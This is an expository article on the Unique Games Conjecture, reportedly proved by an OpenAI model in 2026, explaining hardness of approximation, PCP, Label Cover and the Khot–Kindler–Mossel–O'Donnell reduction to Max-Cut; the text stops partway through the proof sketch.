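# The Unique Games Conjecture and its proof by an AI system

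## What does it mean for a problem to be hard to approximate?

The Unique Games Conjecture is a statement in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. It concerns one simple kind of problem, in which many constraints apply to the same variables. In 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, unless P equals NP (explained below), no fast algorithm can find even a very poor approximate solution to such problems when a nearly perfect one exists. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in a paper dated 23 September 2026. OpenAI published the paper on 6 October, together with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

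OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of that release, does not mention the conjecture by name. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) picked out the conjecture from 372 results and stated its main consequence: for a range of optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get an approximation even slightly better than semidefinite programming provides.

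### Max-Cut and NP-hardness

In an optimization problem, the task is to find the best of many candidate solutions. In Max-Cut, for example, the input is a graph, which is a set of points called vertices with lines called edges between some pairs of them. The task is to divide the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Suppose the graph has five vertices a, b, c, d and e, and six edges that form two triangles, abc and cde, which share only the vertex c. If c is in one group and the other four vertices are in the other, four of the six edges run between the groups. No division does better, because each triangle has at least two corners in the same group, and the edge joining them stays within that group.

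Max-Cut is a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), where the goal is to assign values to variables so that as many constraints as possible hold. The variables are the vertices, the two possible values are the two sides, and each edge is a constraint that its endpoints must be on different sides. The value of an instance is the largest fraction of constraints that an assignment can satisfy, which is 4/6 here.

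One can try all 16 divisions of five vertices, but a hundred vertices have 2⁹⁹ divisions, about 6 × 10²⁹, which is too many to try. Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast, or efficient, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody knows such an algorithm for Max-Cut, and there is good reason to think none exists.

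The class P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does this graph have a cut of at least four edges?" is in NP because the cut itself is the proof. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, defines a reduction from one problem to another as a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP, which few researchers believe.

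One short reduction to Max-Cut starts from this NP-hard problem: given a list of triples of objects, can every object be coloured red or blue so that no triple has only one colour? The reduction draws a triangle for each triple, counting an edge once for each triple that contains it. A triple has both colours exactly when two of its three pairs do, as Håstad notes in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001). So m triples give 3m edges, and the graph has a cut of 2m edges if and only if a good colouring exists. The five-vertex graph above comes from the triples abc and cde. No good colouring exists for seven objects and seven triples arranged so that every pair of objects lies in exactly one triple. The resulting graph has all 21 possible edges, and its best cut, which separates three vertices from four, has 12 edges instead of the required 14.

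### Ratios and gaps

None of this rules out a cut that is nearly the best. The approximation ratio of an algorithm is the size of the solution it finds divided by the size of the best one, in the worst case over all instances. For a maximization problem the ratio is at most 1. For a minimization problem it is at least 1, and smaller is better. (Some papers, Håstad's and Trevisan's among them, write both kinds as numbers above 1.)

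Max-Cut has a simple algorithm with ratio 1/2. It flips a coin to choose a side for each vertex, so each edge crosses with probability 1/2 and, on average, half of all edges cross. A deterministic version places the vertices one at a time, each on the side opposite the majority of its already placed neighbours. Whether an edge crosses is decided when its second endpoint is placed, and at least half of the edges decided at each step cross.

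The triangle reduction doesn't show whether an algorithm can do much better than half. Suppose it starts from 1,000 triples. If a good colouring exists, the best cut has 2,000 edges, and if the best colouring fails on a single triple, it has 1,998. An algorithm with ratio 0.998 might return 1,996 edges in both cases, so we could not tell from its output whether a good colouring exists. Trevisan makes the same point about the standard reductions from 3-SAT, the usual starting point for NP-hardness proofs. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. In the formulas that the classical construction produces, it is always easy to satisfy all clauses but one, so finding an approximate solution is easy even though solving the problem exactly is hard.

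To prove that a problem is hard to approximate, one needs a reduction that creates a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reduction from 3-SAT to some CSP turns every satisfiable formula into an instance of value at least 0.9 and every unsatisfiable formula into an instance of value at most 0.6. Suppose also that a fast algorithm for the CSP has ratio 0.7. If the formula is satisfiable, the algorithm's solution satisfies at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the constraints. If it is not, the solution satisfies at most 0.6 of them, because no assignment does better. These ranges don't overlap, so one can tell from the fraction satisfied whether the formula is satisfiable, which solves 3-SAT exactly. The same argument works for any ratio r with 0.9r > 0.6, or r > 2/3, so unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm for this CSP has a ratio above 2/3. The argument fails at exactly 2/3, because the algorithm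 could then return a solution of value 0.6 in both cases.

In a gap problem, an algorithm must distinguish instances of value at least, for example, 0.9 from instances of value at most 0.6. It may give any answer on instances in between, such as one of value 0.75. The upper number is called the completeness and the lower number the soundness. A gap problem has perfect completeness when its completeness is 1, which means that every yes-instance has an assignment that satisfies every constraint.

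### The PCP theorem

Once one gap problem has been proved NP-hard, reductions can carry the gap to other problems, but proving the first one was difficult. Trevisan explains that the NP-hardness proofs for graph problems before 1990 all encoded the steps of a computation as a formula. One wrong step can turn a rejection into an acceptance, so a formula with no satisfying assignment could still have an assignment that satisfies all but one of its clauses.

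The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in the early 1990s, overcame this difficulty. It states that, for some constant s below 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT formulas of value 1 from those of value at most s. The reduction behind it ensures that if the original instance has no solution, every assignment to the resulting formula violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses, however long the formula is.

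PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs", and the theorem has an equivalent form about proof checking. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a randomized verifier can check by reading a fixed number of its bits. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true statement, and accepts any purported proof of a false one with probability at most 1/2. The other form follows from this one if we treat the bits of the proof as variables. Each outcome of the verifier's coin flips then gives a constraint on the few bits it reads, which is satisfied when the verifier accepts. The number of coin flips is logarithmic in the input's length, so we can list all the outcomes in polynomial time. The resulting list of constraints is a CSP, and the verifier's chance of accepting a proof is the fraction of constraints that the proof satisfies. The terms "completeness"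 and "soundness" come from proof checking.

On its own, the theorem gave weak bounds. For Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, Håstad recounts that the first explicit result, from 1993, ruled out ratios above 93/94 under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and that later work lowered this to 65/66 and then to 77/80, about 0.963. The simplest algorithm has ratio 7/8, or 0.875. To close the remaining distance between the two ratios, researchers needed a starting problem with a much larger gap.

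### Label Cover and parallel repetition

That problem is Label Cover. In its graph, every edge joins a left vertex to a right vertex. Each left vertex takes a label from one list, or alphabet, and each right vertex takes a label from another. Each edge has a rule that maps every left label to exactly one right label, and the edge holds if the rule maps its left vertex's label to its right vertex's label.

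A small formula supplies an example. Take two variables x and y and the four clauses in the table, which no assignment satisfies together. The left vertices are the clauses, and the label of a clause is a pair of truth values for x and y that makes it true. The right vertices are x and y, with labels T and F. An edge holds if the clause and the variable agree about the variable's truth value. Label both x and y with T, and label the clauses as follows:

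| Left vertex | Permitted labels (x, y) | Label chosen | Agrees with x = T | Agrees with y = T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | TT, TF, FT | TT | yes | yes |
| not x or y | TT, FT, FF | TT | yes | yes |
| x or not y | TT, TF, FF | TT | yes | yes |
| not x or not y | TF, FT, FF | TF | yes | no |

Seven of the eight edges hold. All eight cannot, since the labels of x and y would then satisfy all four clauses, so the value is 7/8. The rules run many-to-one: if x has label T, the first clause may have either TT or TF. (In a unique game, each label would match exactly one label on the other side.)

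Applying the same construction to the formulas of the PCP theorem gives seven labels on the left and two on the right, and shows that Label Cover is NP-hard with a small gap. If every assignment leaves at least 1 percent of the clauses false, each of those clauses disagrees with at least one of its three variables, so at least a third of a percent of the edges fail. The gap is then between 1 and about 0.997.

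Parallel repetition widens the gap, which is easiest to see by treating Label Cover as a game. A referee picks an edge at random, asks one player for the label of its left end and asks a second player for the label of its right end. The players may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot talk during the game. They win if their labels satisfy the edge's constraint, and their best chance of winning is the value of the instance. In the repeated game, the referee picks u edges independently and sends each player all u of their questions at once. The players win only if their labels satisfy the constraints on all u edges.

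When a game of value v is repeated u times, each player sees all their questions before answering any, so their answer to one can depend on the others. The value of the repeated game can therefore be larger than vᵘ, which is what it would be if the players had to treat each question separately. Ran Raz proved in 1998 that if v is below 1, the value still falls exponentially with u. It is at most cᵘ, where c is below 1 and depends only on v and the number of possible answers. If v is 1, the value stays at 1, since players with a perfect strategy can use it in every round.

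Repetition also enlarges the alphabet. A label in the repeated game is a list of u old labels, so the alphabet sizes 7 and 2 become 7ᵘ and 2ᵘ. If c were 0.9, it would take 44 repetitions to push the value below 0.01, and the left alphabet would then have about 10³⁷ labels. The graph would grow from n vertices to roughly n⁴⁴, which is impractical but still polynomial in n. Since the bound on the value shrinks exponentially in u and the alphabet grows exponentially in u, the alphabet size is polynomial in the reciprocal of the bound. Khot (2014) states in *Hardness of Approximation* that for every δ > 0, it is NP-hard to tell instances of value 1 from instances of value at most δ, with an alphabet whose size is polynomial in 1/δ. Most proofs of hardness of approximation start from this result.

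### Semidefinite relaxations

The strongest general tool for designing approximation algorithms is the semidefinite program (SDP). For Max-Cut, give each vertex i a number xᵢ, equal to +1 on one side of the cut and −1 on the other. The expression (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 is then 1 if the edge ij crosses the cut and 0 if it does not, so Max-Cut asks for the largest possible sum of this expression over all edges. This is NP-hard. The SDP relaxes the problem by replacing each number with a vector of length 1, in any number of dimensions, and each product with the inner product of the two vectors. Efficient algorithms can solve the relaxation to any desired precision. Its optimum is at least the size of the largest cut, because +1 and −1 are themselves vectors of length 1, but it can be larger. In a triangle, three vectors at angles of 120 degrees have inner products of −1/2, so each edge contributes 3/4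 and the total is 2.25, while the largest cut has 2 edges. For the two triangles that share a corner, the relaxation gives 4.5 and the true optimum is 4. An algorithm must then round the vectors back to a cut while losing as little as possible. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a way to do this that achieves a ratio of about 0.878.

### The state of affairs around 2000

Håstad used Label Cover to determine the best approximation ratio that a fast algorithm can achieve for several problems, assuming P ≠ NP. His method writes each label as a long string of bits and checks the strings with a test that reads only a few bits at a time. Each target problem needs its own test. For Max-3-SAT with exactly three variables in every clause, a random assignment makes each clause false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. In his lecture slides, *Efficient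 approximability of CSPs*, Håstad calls this "the mindless algorithm". He proved that no fast algorithm can achieve a ratio of 7/8 + ε, for any ε > 0, unless P = NP.

Linear equations with three variables each, values 0 or 1, and addition modulo 2 become much harder to approximate when a few of them are wrong. If some assignment satisfies every equation (perfect completeness), Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. If the best assignment satisfies almost all but not every one (completeness just below 1), Gaussian elimination fails, and Håstad showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio noticeably better than the 1/2 of random guessing.

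For other problems the two sides did not meet. Converted to the convention used here, some of the figures that Håstad collected in 2001 are:

| Problem | Best ratio of a fast algorithm | NP-hard to do better than |
|---|---|---|
| Max-3-SAT (three variables per clause) | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Linear equations mod 2, three variables each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Max-2-SAT (two variables per clause) | 0.931 | 21/22 ≈ 0.955 |
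| Max-Cut | 0.878 | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 |
| Vertex Cover (minimization) | 2 | 7/6 ≈ 1.167 |

Vertex Cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. An algorithm nearly as simple as the random assignment achieves a ratio of 2. It repeatedly picks an edge not yet touched and adds both of its ends to the set. Any set that touches every edge must contain at least one of those two ends, so the result is at most twice the smallest possible size. Decades of work have improved on this ratio only by an amount that shrinks to zero as graphs grow. Yet in 2001 nobody could rule out a fast algorithm with a ratio of 1.2 for Vertex Cover, or one with a ratio of 0.9 for Max-Cut.

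Closing these gaps required either better algorithms or better reductions. In August 2026, the problem list entry *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* still gave 16/17 as the limit of NP-hardness for Max-Cut, and its companion *Vertex Cover between √2 and 2* reported that the limit for Vertex Cover had risen only to √2, about 1.414. Khot attributes the difficulty to the games from which the reductions start. For several problems of this kind, researchers did not know how to build a suitable reduction from games with many-to-one rules, but they could build one if each label matched exactly one label on the other side.

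## What does the Unique Games Conjecture say?

A unique game is a Label Cover instance whose constraints are one-to-one. It consists of a graph, a set of k labels that every vertex may take, and a permutation of the labels for each edge. The permutation pairs each label at one end of the edge with exactly one label at the other, and the edge is satisfied if its two ends have paired labels. Max-Cut is the case with k = 2 in which every permutation swaps the two labels.

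### An example modulo 7

Take four variables w, x, y and z with values from 0 to 6, and add modulo 7, so that 5 + 4 = 2. The equations are:

- x = w + 2
- y = x + 4
- z = y + 3
- w = z + 5

Each equation is a permutation constraint with k = 7, because each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. The variables are the corners of a square and the equations are its sides. If w = 0, the first three equations force x = 2, y = 6 and z = 2. The last one requires w = 2 + 5 = 0, which agrees with the starting value. All four equations hold, so the value of the game is 1. Every other starting value of w also works, because adding the same number to all four variables leaves their differences unchanged. For example, w = 1 gives x = 3, y = 0 and z = 3.

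If the last equation is changed to w = z + 6, the numbers around the square add up to 2 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7. All four equations together would then require w = w + 1, which is impossible. Deleting any one equation leaves three that have a common solution, so the value is 3/4 and there is no way to tell which equation is the wrong one.

### Why fully satisfiable games are easy

The same procedure decides whether any unique game has value 1. It gives one vertex a label and follows the edges outward, with each edge forcing the label of the next vertex, until every reachable vertex has a label. It then checks all the edges and, if any fail, starts again with another label for the first vertex. If a perfect labelling exists, it gives the first vertex one of the k labels, and starting from that label reproduces the rest. If the graph is disconnected, the procedure searches each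 connected piece separately. The total work is roughly k times the number of edges.

In the square, trying one starting value would have been enough, but with other permutations the choice can matter. The equations x = 3w, y = x + 1 and w = y + 1, taken modulo 7, form a triangle, and together they give w = 3w + 2. Starting from w = 0 fails, because the only solution is w = 6, with x = 4 and y = 5.

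Richard Lipton's essay *Unique Games: A Three Act Play* (2010) presents unique games as a generalization of colouring a graph with two colours so that neighbours differ. The usual test for whether such a colouring exists is this propagation with k = 2.

Propagation breaks down when a small fraction of the constraints is wrong. It assigns values along a tree and satisfies every edge of the tree, including the wrong ones. Each remaining edge closes a cycle with edges of the tree. In a system like the one above, that edge is violated if exactly one equation in the cycle is wrong. If 1 percent of the equations are wrong, at random, a cycle of 70 equations contains no wrong ones with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about one half. For a cycle of 500, the probability is below 1 percent. Some very large graphs have 20 edges at every vertex and no cycle shorter than 500. On such a graph, propagation satisfies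 the tree, which contains a tenth of the edges, and few other edges if k is large.

Searching for the wrong constraints doesn't help either when they make up a fixed fraction of the total. If only three of 10,000 constraints are wrong, one can delete every possible set of three in turn and run the propagation on the rest. That takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹ attempts, and the count grows only as the cube of the number of constraints. But if 1 percent are wrong, there are more than 10²⁴¹ sets of 100 to try, and the count grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

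A random labelling gives a much weaker guarantee. For any label at one end of an edge, exactly one of the k labels at the other end satisfies the edge, so a random labelling satisfies each edge with probability 1/k. On average, it therefore satisfies 1/k of the edges, or about 14 percent for equations modulo 7. Some labelling does at least as well as the average, so the value of a unique game is at least 1/k.

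### The exact statement

The conjecture says that when k is large, no fast algorithm can do much better than this, even on games that are almost perfectly satisfiable:

> For every ε > 0 and every δ > 0, there is a number k such that it is NP-hard to tell whether a unique game with k labels has value at least 1 − ε or at most δ.

*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) uses a single number for both ε and δ. This is equivalent to the version with separate ε and δ, because hardness with both set to the smaller value implies hardness for the original pair.

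For example, if ε = δ = 0.01 and P does not equal NP, the conjecture implies that for some k, no fast algorithm can always find a labelling that satisfies more than 1 percent of the edges when one satisfying 99 percent exists. With smaller δ and large enough k, it rules out fast algorithms with any constant approximation ratio, however poor.

The number of labels k may depend on ε and δ, but the same k must work for games of every size. It has to depend on δ because a random labelling satisfies a 1/k fraction of the constraints on average. With fewer than 1/δ labels, every game therefore has a value above δ, so there are no low-value games to distinguish from high-value ones. For δ = 0.01, k must be at least 100.

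The dependence on ε comes from an algorithm by Khot, based on semidefinite programming, that satisfies a constant fraction of the constraints when ε is below roughly 1/k¹⁰ (ignoring logarithmic factors). For a fixed k, this rules out hardness with both ε and δ very small, unless P equals NP. Harb (2005) points out in *The Unique Games Conjecture and Some of Its Implications on Inapproximability* that the conjecture can therefore hold only for large alphabets. Later algorithms raised the required alphabet size.

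Finally, ε cannot be zero. Propagation recognizes games of value 1 in polynomial time, so if distinguishing them from games of value at most δ were NP-hard, P would equal NP. The conjecture therefore has completeness just below 1, while the corresponding theorem for Label Cover has perfect completeness.

### The form with linear equations

An equivalent version uses only equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = c modulo a number q, like those in the example, where each equation has its own constant c. For every ε > 0 and δ > 0, there is a q for which it is NP-hard to tell whether a system of these equations has value at least 1 − ε or at most δ.

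One direction of the equivalence is immediate because every such system is a unique game with q labels, so if the systems are hard, unique games are hard too. The converse is surprising because the equations use very few of the possible permutations. Seven labels, for example, have 5,040 permutations, and only seven of them are shifts of the form "add c". Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell proved the converse in 2007 by reducing general unique games to these systems. The modulus q need not equal the original k, but this doesn't matter because the conjecture allows any constant.

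### What Khot wanted it for

Khot (2002), in *On the power of unique 2-prover 1-round games*, stated the conjecture in terms of the game with a referee and two players described earlier. The tutorial notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) trace the word "game" to this formulation. The "provers" are the players, and "1-round" means that each of them answers a single question. Such a game is unique if, for every pair of questions, each answer by one player has exactly one winning answer by the other. In the inconsistent square, the referee picks one of the four equations at random and asks one player for w or y and the other for x or z. The players' best strategy wins with probability 3/4.

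Khot wanted to prove hardness for problems with two variables in each constraint, such as Max-2-SAT. Håstad's method worked well with three variables, and Harb explains where the third one comes from. The method represents each label by a table of bits, called the long code, with one bit for every set S of labels. In a correct table, the bit for S is 1 if the label belongs to S and 0 otherwise. With k labels the table has 2ᵏ bits, so the number of labels must not grow with the input.

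The obvious test of whether two labels obey the rule on an edge uses two bits. The verifier picks a random set F of right labels and reads a bit that records whether the right vertex's label is in F. It then reads a second bit, which records whether the left vertex's label is in F′, the set of all left labels that the rule maps into F. If the labels obey the rule, the two bits agree.

However, F′ can reveal which edge the verifier is testing. In the small Label Cover instance of the previous section, the clause "x or y" has the labels TT, TF and FT. If the verifier is comparing the clause with x, TT and TF both map to T, so F′ contains both or neither. If it is comparing the clause with y, F′ contains both TT and FT or neither. A player who sees F′ = {TT, TF} therefore knows that the other question was about x. The two players can agree in advance on a value for x, and the one with the clause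 can then give an answer that fits it, so they pass the test even when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

Håstad solved this by hiding F′. The verifier picks a second random set G of left labels and reads the bits for G and for the set of labels that lie in exactly one of G and F′. Each of these two sets looks completely random on its own. With the bit for F, the test now reads three bits and checks whether their sum is even. This check is a linear equation with three variables, which is why the method suited such equations so well. Håstad's actual test also adds a little random noise.

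In a unique game, the rule is a permutation, so F′ is a relabelled copy of F. If F is uniformly random, so is F′, whichever edge the verifier picked. F′ therefore reveals nothing about the other question, and the reason for the third bit no longer applies. One still has to prove that tables which pass a two-bit test often enough yield good labels, and Harb notes that these proofs rely on deep theorems in Fourier analysis. But two-bit tests can lead directly to hardness results for problems with two variables per constraint.

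Khot first applied the conjecture to Min-2SAT-Deletion, the problem of deleting as few clauses as possible from a formula with two variables per clause so that the rest can all be true at once. Assuming the conjecture, he showed that no constant approximation ratio is possible unless P equals NP. According to Harb, it is hard to distinguish formulas in which a fraction ε of the clauses must be deleted from those in which the fraction is roughly √ε. For ε = 0.0001, these fractions are 0.01 percent and about 1 percent. They differ by a factor of about 100, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

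### d-to-1 games

Khot also proposed a family of conjectures that keep perfect completeness but relax uniqueness. In a d-to-1 game, each left label fits exactly one right label, and each right label fits up to d left labels. (Fei and colleagues require exactly d.) The game is unique when d = 1. The rules for the clause "x or y" above are 2-to-1.

The d-to-1 conjecture is that for every d ≥ 2 and every ε > 0, there is an alphabet size for which it is NP-hard to distinguish d-to-1 games of value 1 from those of value at most ε. Propagation no longer rules out hardness for games of value 1, because although a left label still determines its right neighbour's label, a right label leaves up to d possibilities on the left. With d = 2, a path with 20 right-to-left steps allows up to 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. If "d-to-1" is defined as "up to d", the case d = 2 is the strongest conjecture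 in the family, since every 2-to-1 game is then also a 3-to-1 game, and so on.

The conjecture is difficult because d must stay fixed while ε shrinks. The Label Cover instances that come directly from 3-SAT are 4-to-1, because four of the seven labels of a clause such as "x or y or z" make x true and three make it false. But their value in the unsatisfiable case is close to 1, and parallel repetition lowers it only by increasing d. After u repetitions the game is 4ᵘ-to-1, so the 44 repetitions in the earlier example would give d ≈ 3 × 10²⁶.

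By 2018, researchers had proved the d-to-1 conjecture for d = 2 with completeness just below 1. Fei and colleagues give a proof for d = 4 with perfect completeness in an October 2026 manuscript. The difference in completeness matters most for graph colouring, where the promise is that some colouring satisfies every edge. The Unique Games Conjecture allows a small fraction of the constraints to fail even in the good case, so its proof does not settle the d-to-1 conjectures.

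## Why does it make the best Max-Cut algorithm unbeatable?

The best known approximation ratio for Max-Cut rose from 1/2 to about 0.878 in the mid-1990s and has not improved since. In *Optimal Inapproximability Results for MAX-CUT and Other 2-Variable CSPs*, Khot, Kindler and colleagues (2005) proved that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to approximate Max-Cut within any larger ratio. Their proof turns a game with a huge number of labels into a graph whose vertices have only two choices each, and the hardness threshold it yields exactly matches the best known ratio.

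### The Goemans–Williamson algorithm

*Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* presented the Goemans-Williamson algorithm, which starts from the relaxation described earlier. The relaxation gives each vertex i a vector vᵢ of length 1. The inner product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle θ between them, so an edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the sum that the relaxation maximizes. This is 0 if the two vectors coincide and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The optimum therefore places the vectors of neighbouring vertices as far apart as the rest of the graph allows.

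To get a cut from the vectors, the algorithm picks a random hyperplane through the origin and splits the vertices by which side their vectors lie on. In practice, it draws a random vector r, with each coordinate from a normal distribution, and splits the vertices by the sign of vᵢ·r.

An edge crosses this cut with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between its two vectors. The two vectors span a plane, and the hyperplane meets that plane in a line through the origin whose direction is uniformly random. A half turn returns the line to itself, so its possible directions cover π radians. The line separates the vectors when it runs through the angle between them, which accounts for θ of those π radians.

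The table compares this probability with what the relaxation counts for the same edge.

| Angle θ | Contribution to the relaxation, (1 − cos θ)/2 | Probability of crossing the cut, θ/π | Probability divided by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.879 |
| 144° | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 160° | 0.970 | 0.889 | 0.917 |
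| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column is (2/π)·θ/(1 − cos θ), which has a minimum of about 0.87857 at 2.3311 radians, or 133.6 degrees. The algorithm therefore cuts each edge, whatever its angle, with probability at least 0.878 times the edge's contribution to the relaxation, so the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxation's optimum. That optimum is at least the size of the largest cut, so the expected cut is also at least 0.878 times the largest cut.

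On a cycle of five vertices, the relaxation places neighbours at 144 degrees and has an optimum of about 4.52. A random hyperplane cuts 5 × 0.8 = 4 edges on average, which is the best possible, so the ratio is below 1 only because the relaxation overestimates the best cut. On the Petersen graph, which has 10 vertices and 15 edges, the algorithm also falls short of the best cut. The relaxation gives 12.5 and the best cut has 12 edges, but a random hyperplane cuts only about 11 on average.

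On most graphs, the algorithm does better than its worst-case guarantee. Goemans and Williamson tested it on several types of random graph, taking the best of 50 hyperplanes each time, and the cuts were usually within 4 percent of the relaxation's optimum and always within 9 percent. The guarantee also improves when the best cut contains more than 84.5 percent of the edges. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if the best cut contains all but a small fraction η of the edges, the algorithm finds a cut containing a fraction of about 1 − (2/π)√η of them. For a graph whose best cut contains 99 percent of the edges, that is about 93.6 percent.

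Researchers tried to do better by adding constraints to the semidefinite program, rounding the vectors differently and improving the cut locally afterwards. Some of these ideas helped on special graphs, but none raised the general ratio above 0.878. Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman proved that the integrality gap, the worst-case ratio between the true optimum and the relaxation's, is also 0.878. So no rounding method could guarantee a larger fraction of this relaxation's optimum. Their result did not rule out doing better with a stronger relaxation or a different kind of algorithm.

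### Writing a label as a table of signs

To rule out every fast algorithm, Khot and colleagues reduced unique games to Max-Cut. They used the long code from Håstad's method, but wrote each set of labels as a string x of M signs (+1 or −1), where M is the number of labels. Each vertex w has a table with one entry for every such string. If w has label i, the correct entry for x is the i-th sign of x. With three labels, for example, the table has eight entries, and if w has label 2, the correct entry for (+1, −1, +1) is −1.

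A correct table is thus a function f(x) = xᵢ that depends on only one coordinate. Complexity theorists call it a dictator because it resembles an election in which one voter decides the outcome.

In the Max-Cut graph, each table entry is a vertex, and its side of the cut determines the entry's sign. Every cut therefore fills in all the tables, usually with functions that are not dictators. The edges must be arranged so that dictators produce large cuts and functions unrelated to any label produce smaller ones.

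This arrangement is called a dictatorship test. For a single table f, the test picks a random string x and flips each of its signs independently with probability p to get a second string y. It accepts if f(x) and f(y) differ. Each possible pair (x, y) is an edge weighted by the probability that the test picks it, so the probability that the test accepts is the fraction of the weight that crosses the cut.

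The correlation ρ between the strings is the average of xᵢyᵢ, which is 1 − 2p. Khot and colleagues flip more than half of the signs, so ρ is negative. At p ≈ 0.845, the value that gives the strongest result, ρ is about −0.689.

A dictator passes exactly when the test flips its own coordinate, so its chance is 0.845. Majority functions, which return the more common sign among some odd number of coordinates, do worse:

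| Function | Largest influence of a coordinate | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 0.845 |
| Majority of 3 | 1/2 | 0.799 |
| Majority of 5 | 3/8 | 0.779 |
| Majority of very many | close to 0 | about 0.742 |

The influence of a coordinate is the probability that flipping it alone changes the value of the function on a random string. For the majority function on three coordinates, flipping one changes the value only if the other two disagree, which happens half the time.

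The limit of 0.742 matches the figure for 133.6 degrees in the first table because the vote totals behave like the projections in the Goemans–Williamson algorithm. When there are many voters, the totals for x and y are sums of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem they behave like a pair of normal variables with correlation ρ. Projecting two unit vectors with inner product ρ onto a random direction r, as the algorithm does, gives the same pair. Here ρ is −0.689, the cosine of 133.6 degrees, so the two totals have opposite signs with probability 133.6/180, or 0.742.

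### Majority Is Stablest

Besides this comparison, the reduction needs a bound on every function in which no coordinate has much influence, because a cut can fill the tables with any functions.

Khot and colleagues conjectured one in the first version of their paper and called it Majority Is Stablest. The noise stability of a function f at correlation ρ is the average of f(x)f(y) over pairs of strings with that correlation. It is high if f tends to keep its value when noise changes some of the input. The theorem takes any ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any ε > 0. It provides a threshold δ > 0 such that, if f has average 0 and no coordinate has influence above δ, the noise stability of f is at most

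1 − (2/π) arccos ρ + ε.

Up to ε, this is the stability of a majority vote among very many voters. The theorem has to exclude dictators because they are more stable. It also has to exclude functions with a large average, since a constant function never changes its value.

Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved the conjecture in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. Their main tool, the invariance principle, extends the central limit theorem from sums to polynomials. If no coordinate has much influence on a low-degree polynomial, replacing the random signs with normal variables hardly changes the distribution of its values. This moves the question to a space with full rotational symmetry, where Christer Borell had already proved that cutting with a hyperplane is the most stable way to divide the space into two equal parts.

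Khot and colleagues showed that weighted majorities also reach the bound if no single weight is large. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that only functions close to weighted majorities come near it. Gil Kalai had earlier conjectured a special case of the bound in voting theory, while studying how often majority votes among several candidates produce cycles.

The theorem covers positive correlations, but the Max-Cut test uses a negative one. If x and y have correlation −0.689, then x and −y have correlation 0.689. Some functions, such as majority, change sign whenever their whole input does. Such a function differs on x and y exactly when it takes the same value on x and −y, so the theorem applies directly. Any other function is the sum of a part with this property and a part that stays the same when the input changes sign, and the second part can only lower the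 chance of passing. A function without influential coordinates therefore passes with probability at most 0.742 + ε, and the condition on the average is no longer needed. A constant function, for instance, never passes.

### From a unique game to a graph

Khot and colleagues use the same two bits to check both the tables and the rules of the game. Testing the tables one at a time would not be enough, because every table could be a perfect dictator while the labels they encode break every rule.

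They start from a unique game whose edges run between a left set V and a right set W, and they write tables only for the vertices in W. The test works as follows:

1. Pick a random vertex v in V and, independently, two random neighbours w and w′ of v.
2. Pick a random string x with one sign for each label of v.
3. Rearrange x according to the rule on the edge between v and w, so that each label of w receives the sign of its partner at v.
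4. Do the same for w′, and then flip each sign of the result with probability 0.845.
5. Look up the first string in w's table and the second string in w′'s table, and accept if the two entries differ.

Suppose the labels are the numbers modulo 7 and the rules are v = w + 2 and v = w′ + 5. If v has label 6, both rules hold when w has label 4 and w′ has label 1. The table for w returns the sign at position 4 of its string, which is x₆. The table for w′ returns the sign at position 1 of its string, which is x₆ flipped with probability 0.845. The two entries therefore differ with probability 0.845.

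If a labelling satisfies all but a fraction η of the game's edges, it satisfies both edges in the test with probability at least 1 − 2η. Writing the labels as correct tables then gives a cut with at least (1 − 2η) × 0.845 of the total weight. For η = 0.001 that is 0.843, so the small fraction of violated constraints that the Unique Games Conjecture allows in its yes-instances barely reduces the cut's weight.

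The graph has 2ᴹ vertices for each vertex in W. Since M does not depend on the size of the game, the reduction runs in polynomial time. The edges have weights, but Pierluigi Crescenzi, Riccardo Silvestri and Luca Trevisan had already shown that weighted and unweighted Max-Cut have the same best ratio.

### Recovering labels from a large cut

The harder half of the proof must show that when a game has very low value, no cut of the resulting graph contains much more than 0.742 of the weight. Khot and colleagues assume that some cut contains more than 0.742 + ε and use it to build a labelling that satisfies more of the game's constraints than its value allows.

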